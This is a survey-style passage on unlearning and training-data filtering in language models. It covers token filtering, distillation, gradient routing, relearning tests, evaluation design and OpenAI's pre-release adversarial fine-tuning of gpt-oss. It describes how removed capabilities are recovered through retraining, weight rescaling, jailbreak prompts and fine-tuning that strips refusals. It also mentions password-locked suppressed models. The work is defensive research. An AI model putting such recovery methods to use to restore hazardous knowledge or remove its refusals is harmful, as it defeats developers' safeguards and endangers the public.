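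Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, such as the rest of an economics article that contains one medical paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as a related subject that the model should keep. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens for the token-filtered model as for a model unlearned with RMU.

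A linear probe could still identify medical tokens from the filtered models' hidden states almost as well as from the unfiltered model's. So a model's hidden states can indicate the subject of a text even when the model contains little information about that subject.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

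| Method (models with about 1 billion parameters) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

The combination needed 2.09 million tokens, which is 20 times as many as filtering alone but only 0.01% of the number the model had seen in its original training. Part of the gain may come from suppressing medical knowledge that had slipped through the filter. The rest would mean that gradient ascent had made medicine harder to learn. That could be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't mean the model knew less about medicine than one that had never seen any.

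These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, and the difference probably comes more from the tests than from the filters. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style, whereas WMDP tests factual knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning rate for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used a single one. Comparisons between methods are therefore reliable only within a study.

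Some developers of biological models already filter dangerous material out of their training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models became worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good at predictions about other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing time.

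Developers of general language models publish less about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some capabilities, but warns of high costs, errors and damage to data quality.

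### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Filtering has to happen before training. Distillation can start from a finished model, because it trains a second network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of an existing teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how much depends on the student's starting weights. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone, which served as the retain-only model. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student was the bilingual model itself, and the other started from random weights. Training minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

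KL divergence = sum over tokens of *p*(teacher) × log(*p*(teacher) / *p*(student))

This is zero when every token has the same probability under both models, and both students came close to zero. Their outputs showed no more knowledge of Korean than the English-only model's did. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the student that had started from random weights, which learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the forgotten skills were multiplication and division.

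This is strong evidence that matching a retain-only model's outputs does not necessarily erase the knowledge. The bilingual student copied those outputs almost perfectly, but its Korean was still easy to restore. Methods such as gradient difference try to approximate the same outputs without a retain-only model to copy.

A developer who already had a retain-only model wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had been through ordinary unlearning as the teacher. They trained a student, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's output probabilities. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or hidden states, which may still hold the forgotten material. If the output probabilities reflect almost no knowledge of Korean, the student can learn very little Korean from them. The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly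 than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

The result depends on how good the teacher is. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU got 62% of the retained problems right and 6.8% of the forgotten ones. A teacher trained to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on the forgotten problems got 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well. A teacher's probabilities might also contain traces of the forgotten material too faint to affect its answers, and a student trained on enough of those probabilities could conceivably learn some of it. One of the researchers has since pointed to evidence against this. Hidden traits can pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated text, but apparently only when both started from the same weights.

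Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and uses the result as the student:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

Here α sets the amount of damage, from 0 for none to 1 for complete replacement, and β scales the random numbers. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a random number of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that shrinking alone also worked. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one until it had regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained material or the training data ran out.

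Greater damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest settings, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

UNDO's results were less impressive in a more realistic test on WMDP. It made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model slower to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 4.88% on average. Other methods designed to resist relearning had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with a longer repair.

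One of the researchers has since come to doubt that any method can remove a capability from a finished model both robustly and with little compute. They think a developer has to damage the network enough to break up the structure behind the capability, then repair the model and test whether the capability returns. Even that much damage isn't guaranteed to work. The researcher presents this as a personal view and has no formal proof.

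### Confining knowledge so that it can be cut out

Another option is to decide during training where the unwanted knowledge will be stored. Each training step uses a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that chosen text updates only a chosen part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reports a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small group of units in the first eight layers, then deleted those units. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology texts but only 0.032 higher on general web text. The difference remained when they left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted units had stored more than those words.

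Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some weights in every layer for unwanted material. How a text affects the network depends on its label:

| Label of the text | Weights that process it | Weights that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Wanted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
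| None | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. After they removed this part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million.

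Masking made training on everything else about 5 to 6% less efficient, which may explain its small advantage over the narrower filter. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model of equal general ability, whose training they had stopped early, the two relearned at a similar pace.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went further and gave each unwanted subject its own small module beside the MLP in every layer:

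layer output = core(*h*) + *m₁* × module₁(*h*) + … + *mₙ* × moduleₙ(*h*)

Here *h* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but only sometimes updates the shared core. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run can produce 16 models, one for each combination of the four subjects. They compared five of these with five separately filtered models, which took five times as much computation to train.

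With a module turned off, the model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model, and the two methods gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But this relearning test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect more training to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

Switching a module off blocks its knowledge without removing it, much as an anaesthetic blocks a nerve. The knowledge is missing only from copies of the model that don't include the module's weights.

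### What filters miss and what models can work out

Every filter makes mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. The missed documents may matter more as models grow, because larger models can learn more from a few examples. Rathi and Radford describe an early case in which the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They found that a developer with a poor classifier can still filter effectively by lowering the threshold for removal, though this also removes more harmless text.

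Masking seems less affected by missed documents. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They suggest that once the reserved weights have been trained on the labelled Spanish stories, the unlabelled ones mostly update those weights too.

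Roland and colleagues found a similar benefit when half their training data had no labels. With the modules turned off, their model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. A model 60% of the way through training can still predict a good deal, but much of that ability may be general language skill. In a test on children's stories with complete labels, even filtering left one forgotten topic at 65%.

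Models can also infer removed knowledge from the data that remains. Maiwald and colleagues' largest unfiltered protein model was much better than their smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models that had never seen a protein labelled as viral still made 36% of that improvement (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). They must have learned from other proteins, including some that closely resemble viral ones. This is not a failure by the standard of a retain-only model, but it gives little reassurance to a developer who wants the ability gone, especially as the filtered models improved with size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with size, so filtering became more effective in relative terms.

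Filtering also can't stop someone from putting the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two withstood both retraining and a prompt that supplied the missing material.

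O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find such documents can read them without a model. This argument is weaker for people who need a model to explain what they have found. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible benefit for a developer who keeps control of the model and could supply the documents only to trusted users.

The damage to neighbouring subjects varies. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exams. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers to exam questions, which rises as those answers become less likely. In their models with about 1 billion parameters, filtering documents raised the loss by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology. Adding gradient ascent during training raised it by 4.09 and 0.59, so nearly all the extra damage was in medicine. In their smallest model, the loss in biology rose by 1.01, perhaps because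 a small network has less capacity to represent the two subjects separately.

Slow relearning is an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that a model can contain no information about the harmful material and still learn it quickly. One reason is that a network's weights can be rescaled in ways that leave its answers identical but change how fast further training alters it. In short training runs on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, rescaling the weights removed the filtered model's advantage and could even reverse it.

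Rosati and colleagues argue that filtering may add little resistance to relearning of its own. Their result doesn't show that the filtered model had kept any hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models the same way except for the data, so the filter is still the most likely reason for the original gap. But an attacker can rescale the weights, so a developer can't treat slow relearning under one set of conditions as a guarantee.

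### Capabilities with no separable data or location

All of these approaches need a boundary around what they remove. A filter needs documents that contain the unwanted material and little else of value, and a module needs labelled text to learn from. These requirements can be met reasonably well for virology or Korean. They are much harder to meet for the ability to find security holes in software, because the texts that teach the underlying skills also teach ordinary programming.

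The researcher who came to doubt that unlearning could be done with little compute makes a related argument about the network itself. Training keeps whatever weights help predict text, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. A capability that people regard as one thing may not correspond to any single part of the network, so removing it may mean rebuilding structure that other abilities use. This would explain why retraining restores so much after ordinary unlearning. The argument doesn't rule out erasing isolated facts, such as the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's tests, which no other ability depended on.

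Gradient routing addresses part of this argument, because it gives the knowledge a location that ordinary training would not. It is still unclear how much harmful knowledge it can separate from the rest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful capability that overlaps heavily with useful ones may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method. They also judged success by how well their models predicted text, such as cybersecurity research papers, but a model that predicts those papers badly might still be able to break into a computer.

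O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific facts because only a small share of documents contains them. It may work less well for tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts and a model may learn them from many kinds of text. When the team tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, the filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Some models may even need to see harmful text to learn to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford did not find this problem with medicine, where the model only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

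## What an unlearning evaluation should test

Every method for removing knowledge can leave some of it behind, so a developer has to test the result, and the choice of tests depends on what the developer wants to claim. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the claim that a model behaves almost exactly like one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would call other goals suppression, editing or refusal. One reason is that an instruction to forget a fact has no clear boundary. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, for example, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. A list of documents to remove settles the question, because the model may then say whatever it would have said if it had never been trained on them.

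That standard won't suit a developer who wants the model never to give a particular answer, since a retrained model may still give it. Even so, every test below needs a retrained model for comparison.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't express the material | Ask about it directly | Scores no higher than a retain-only model |
| It doesn't express the material when asked in other ways | Reword and translate the questions, change the task format, sample many answers | Scores no higher than a retain-only model given the same prompts |
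| Its hidden states reveal no more than a retain-only model's | Use the same probe on both models | The probe does no better on the unlearned model |
| It recovers no faster than a retain-only model | Retrain both on some forgotten facts and test them on others | No excess recovery and no higher final score |
| It can't do the tasks that the knowledge served | Set new tasks that don't repeat the forget set | Does no better than a retain-only model |

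Asking the model directly is the easiest test, but the result depends on how the tester scores the answers. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) checked 12 measures on 60 small models, half trained on the TOFU facts to be forgotten and half on similar text without those facts. Counting the words an answer shares with the right one separated the two groups with a score of only 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. An answer can match most of the words and still get the fact wrong. The truth ratio scored 0.95 and extraction strength 0.92.

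In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) use a language model, rather than word matching, to judge whether the unlearned model's answer most resembles the true answer, the retain-only model's answer or a deliberately wrong one. They can then count how often the unlearned model answers as the retain-only model would, which is closer to the goal than counting its mistakes.

The format of the question matters too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 methods on WMDP with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Models unlearned with NPO and similar methods revealed almost nothing about the forgotten material in open-ended answers, while RMU models revealed a moderate amount. But the NPO models had become much worse at open-ended questions about other subjects, even though their multiple-choice scores looked normal.

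Studies disagree about how well unlearning carries over to other languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used translations of TOFU. After a Llama 3 model unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors in English, it passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi in its own script. Translation errors are an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi translations. However, failing this test shows only that the model differs from the retain-only model, and damage to its Hindi could also cause a difference.

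*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the effects of unlearning mostly stay within one language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. Transfer can also depend on which language the unlearning is done in. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference left a score of 0.519 for access to the forgotten answers in English, while unlearning in English with the same method left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali.

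*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that only 2.95% of plainly translated questions brought out forgotten answers, while manipulative English prompts succeeded 73 to 84% of the time. The low figure is reassuring only if the original model could answer the questions in those languages. A model that had learned the facts from English text might have failed the translated questions before any unlearning. Testers should therefore also give every translated question to the original model.

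The tester can examine hidden states by training a probe, moving the states between models, or using J-Access. Each method can miss what another finds, so a low reading from one is weak support for the claim.

Relearning tests have the opposite weakness. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests supply so much new information that they may teach the model the material again. The paper recommends adding as little information as possible and considering the task on which the model is tested. Leaving the test facts out of the retraining follows the first recommendation, and measuring excess recovery accounts for whatever the model still learns.

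Dorna and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference:

relearning score = gain of the retain-only model / gain of the unlearned model, limited to 1

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model improves no faster than the retain-only model. Testers should report the gains alongside this ratio, because it doesn't show their size. The ratio is 0.5 whether the models gain 20 and 40 points or 1 and 2 points, and the smaller gains could easily be noise.

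The claim about tasks matters most when the model learned a skill from the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to remove their influence. A model that refuses to answer those problems will pass the direct test, but the solutions may have made it better at mathematics in general. The tester should therefore give it different kinds of problems and compare the results with a retain-only model's. If the retain-only model is worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model should be worse too. Many developers would rather keep the skill, but then they can't claim to have removed the data's influence.

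### Controls

Doctors check that a nerve block has numbed the skin before they draw conclusions from any remaining pain. An unlearning test needs a similar check, because it may find nothing even when the model still has the material. The tester should run every test on a model that certainly still has the material but doesn't express it. Training a LoRA adapter to withhold the answers produces such a model, because the original weights stay unchanged. If the tests don't detect the material in this model, passing them is weak evidence of unlearning. Even tests that do detect it might miss knowledge hidden in another way, so it is better to use several such models, including some that answer only when given a password.

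Training several retain-only models from different random starting points, rather than just one, would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

The tester also has to check that the model still works, especially in subjects close to the forgotten one. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) added two measures to WMDP in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. One is the model's highest accuracy across a range of prompts designed to draw out the knowledge, such as solved examples and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The other is its accuracy on 100 harmless questions per subject about closely related topics. The table gives some of their biology results.

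| Model | Direct questions | Most effective prompts | General exam (MMLU) | Harmless related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| Llama, RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| Llama, NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| Zephyr, original | 66% | – | 59% | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 47% |

On direct questions, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama look equally good, but the special prompts recovered far more knowledge from SimNPO. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is much more robust. This is doubtful for Llama, because its RMU version did no better than guessing on harmless biology questions and may have lost the ability to answer any biology question. The Zephyr result is more convincing because general ability survived, although accuracy on the related questions fell by half. A language model wrote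 those questions, and a human expert checked only the ones on cybersecurity.

The score for the most effective prompts seems to leave out direct questions. After SimNPO, Zephyr scored 46% on direct questions but only 41% under the prompts described as most effective. A worst-case score should cover every prompt tried, including the simplest.

Finally, the tests have to stay out of training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* showed that penalising J-Access lowered its score, but more answers came back after retraining. Choosing between finished models can cause a milder form of the same problem. Dorna and colleagues gave each unlearning method 27 tuning runs, and a developer who keeps whichever of 27 settings has the best test score is also optimising for the test. Developers should therefore hold back some of the questions and probes until they have chosen the final model.

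### A worked example

In this invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on repair manuals from two pump manufacturers, and one of them withdraws its permission. The company has the model unlearn that manufacturer's manuals. For comparison, it fine-tunes the same starting model on only the other manufacturer's manuals. It also makes a suppressed model by adding an adapter to the model fine-tuned on both sets.

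Testers write 1,000 questions about unrelated facts in the forgotten manuals, such as the meanings of error codes. They use 800 of the facts to train the probe and retrain the models, and hold out the other 200. They also write 1,000 descriptions of new pump faults for the models to diagnose. Before starting, they decide that the unlearned model passes a test only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the retain-only model is below 5 percentage points.

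| Test (invented numbers) | Original | Suppressed | Retain-only | Unlearned | Lead over retain-only (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 90% | 2% | 12% | 11% | −4 to 2 | Pass |
| Reworded, translated and repeated questions | 97% | 55% | 30% | 29% | −5 to 3 | Pass |
| Probe, held-out facts | 85% | 74% | 20% | 24% | −4 to 12 | Unclear |
| Held-out facts after retraining | 92% | 86% | 15% | 58% | 35 to 51 | Fail |
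| Diagnosing new faults | 70% | 61% | 41% | 40% | −5 to 3 | Pass |

The company can say that the model doesn't express the manuals' contents under the conditions tested, but not that the contents have been erased, because retraining on 800 other facts brought back many of the held-out ones. Inferring the held-out facts from those 800 doesn't explain the recovery, because the retain-only model would then have gained more than 3 points. Repairing a damaged model doesn't explain it either, because the unlearned model should then have started well below the retain-only one, and the testers find no difference in general ability between the two.

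The probe result is unclear because 200 questions are too few to rule out a lead of 12 points. This doesn't weaken the relearning result, since a probe can miss facts stored in the weights. The pass on diagnosing faults applies only to the model before retraining. Relearned facts may restore the skill, so the testers should repeat that test on the retrained model.

If customers can only send the model questions, the company might reasonably keep using it, but it shouldn't publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. If the company's agreement with the manufacturer requires removing the manuals' influence, the model isn't good enough even for private use. The company already has a retain-only model, so the simplest solution is to use that one.

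### Matching the tests to access

Users who can only send questions to a model can't read its hidden states or retrain it, so the most important tests for that kind of service are direct questions, reworded questions and manipulative prompts. The operator can also limit how often people ask, which makes repeated sampling harder, though users can split the questions between accounts.

The operator also controls how the model samples its answers. One common setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Another, temperature, controls how evenly the model chooses among them. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p had the larger effect on leakage from TOFU models. With top-p at 0.2, taking more samples revealed little more, even at a high temperature. An operator could keep top-p low, but anyone with the weights can choose their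 own settings. A tester therefore has to use the deployed service's settings, or the most revealing ones if the weights are public.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Relearning tests are essential for such models, and they should include harmless text as well as text on the forgotten subject. In one TOFU experiment, training on questions about other authors brought back forgotten names, and a company that screened customers' training data for hazardous content would have no reason to reject such questions.

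Models with public weights require the widest range of tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, direct weight edits, distillation and merging with other models among the changes outsiders can make. It notes that current safeguards typically fail across this range. The developer also can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a better way to recover what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk depends partly on outsiders' resources and goals, which the developer doesn't control.

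*SoK* suggests that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression seems enough only while the weights stay private, because anyone who steals them also gets the suppressed knowledge. A request to delete personal data differs because the person may object to the data's influence on the model even if no one can extract it.

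### The missing retain-only model

Developers can train retain-only models for small experiments, but nobody retrains a frontier model just to leave out a forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models and notes that evaluations rely on indirect measures instead.

Yoon, Jun and No propose three substitutes. If the developer added the forget set during fine-tuning, they can repeat only that stage without it, as in the pump example. This is the closest substitute if the earlier training data didn't contain the same material.

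If the forget set entered training earlier, the developer can compare the unlearned model with the last copy saved before the set appeared. Rezaei and colleagues note that developers routinely save such copies, called checkpoints, during training. But the checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. It may do badly on a question because it lacks general skills, which would make the unlearned model seem to have retained more than it has. For knowledge scattered throughout the training data, such as basic virology, there may be no useful checkpoint.

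The remaining substitute is to train smaller models with and without the material. *Deep Ignorance* already provides such models for hazardous biology. A tester could unlearn the unfiltered model and measure how much more it recovers than the filtered one. The result might not hold for a much larger model.

A developer who plans ahead could also mix invented facts into the original training data, then unlearn them along with the real material. A model that had never seen those facts would have to guess, so the guessing rate could replace the retain-only model's score. This would test the removal of isolated facts, but not of a capability that draws on many sources. Yoon, Jun and No want developers to state what any substitute approximates and leaves out. A developer without a reasonable substitute should claim only that the model doesn't disclose the material.

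*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term. Developers usually train a model in stages, and two models trained on the same data in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues proved that gradient ascent can magnify this difference.

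A model with a single weight θ shows how. It predicts *y* as *x*θ, and gradient ascent increases its squared error:

new θ = θ + 2η*x*(*x*θ − *y*)

Here η sets the size of each step. Suppose two such models start with weights that differ by Δ. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels *y* and leaves:

difference after *t* steps = (1 + 2η*x*²)^*t* × Δ

If 2η*x*² is 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The full theorem shows that the predictions of linear models with many weights also move apart exponentially, so eventually the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowing the order of training, and matching retraining.

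The theorem is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a linear model almost always diverges if it runs for long enough, so it would miss the retrained model regardless of the training order. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, such as gradient difference and RMU.

The experiments are more relevant because the models diverged after only a few steps. Yu and colleagues trained five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instruction following, TOFU facts, mathematics and refusal of unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions and then unlearned it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when refusal training had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematical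 accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

Training order can also affect how far forgetting spreads. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two wordings of the same unsafe answers, then made it unlearn one. The other wording also became unlikely in only two of the six training orders.

These experiments didn't include retrained models. Retraining in a different order would also give a different model, so divergence alone doesn't show that any particular model missed its own target. A tester can partly address this by training the retain-only model in the same order as the original, leaving out only the forget set. The results are also a reason to test each finished model, even if the same method has worked on another model trained on the same data. Benchmarks such as TOFU usually test unlearning immediately after the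 facts are taught, the order in which unlearning tended to be slowest.

### Current practice

Researchers can already run many of these tests with *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software library that covers TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Dorna and colleagues used it to rank eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of their scores for memorisation, privacy and general usefulness. The table shows some of the results. A higher memorisation score means the model reveals less of the forgotten material.

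| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranks first, largely because it stays close to the retain-only model. The privacy score lowers gradient difference's result for forgetting too much, but the combined score can still rise with some excessive forgetting. A model with the retain-only model's privacy and usefulness but a memorisation score of 0.60 would get a combined score of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the retain-only model itself. Scoring each model by its distance from the retain-only model would avoid this.

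The library also includes relearning, quantization and probing tests, but the ranking does not use them. Dorna and colleagues used relearning and quantization to check the measures themselves. Extraction strength performed best overall. Tests of whether a text had been in the training data separated the 60 models well but were unreliable after retraining or quantization. This is a problem for anyone who relies on them to show that private data is gone.

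A different concern for developers of large models is whether outsiders could make a released model dangerous. Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

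OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen kinds of answers, to reduce the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including WMDP's. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

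This test doesn't distinguish retained knowledge from new learning. A decision about releasing weights doesn't require that distinction, because it matters whether an attacker can obtain a dangerous model, wherever its knowledge comes from. But the test can't show whether a developer has removed anything, and its result applies only to the training methods available at the time. Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with other companies' open-weight models that hadn't had the same training. This comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with those models, so it may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

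OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The models scored about equally on biology tests, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half the text may be enough to learn the same facts, and the models may have differed in other ways.

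Adversarial fine-tuning tests before release are rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, whose developer had reported such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, recommends treating them as a necessary step before any open-weight release.
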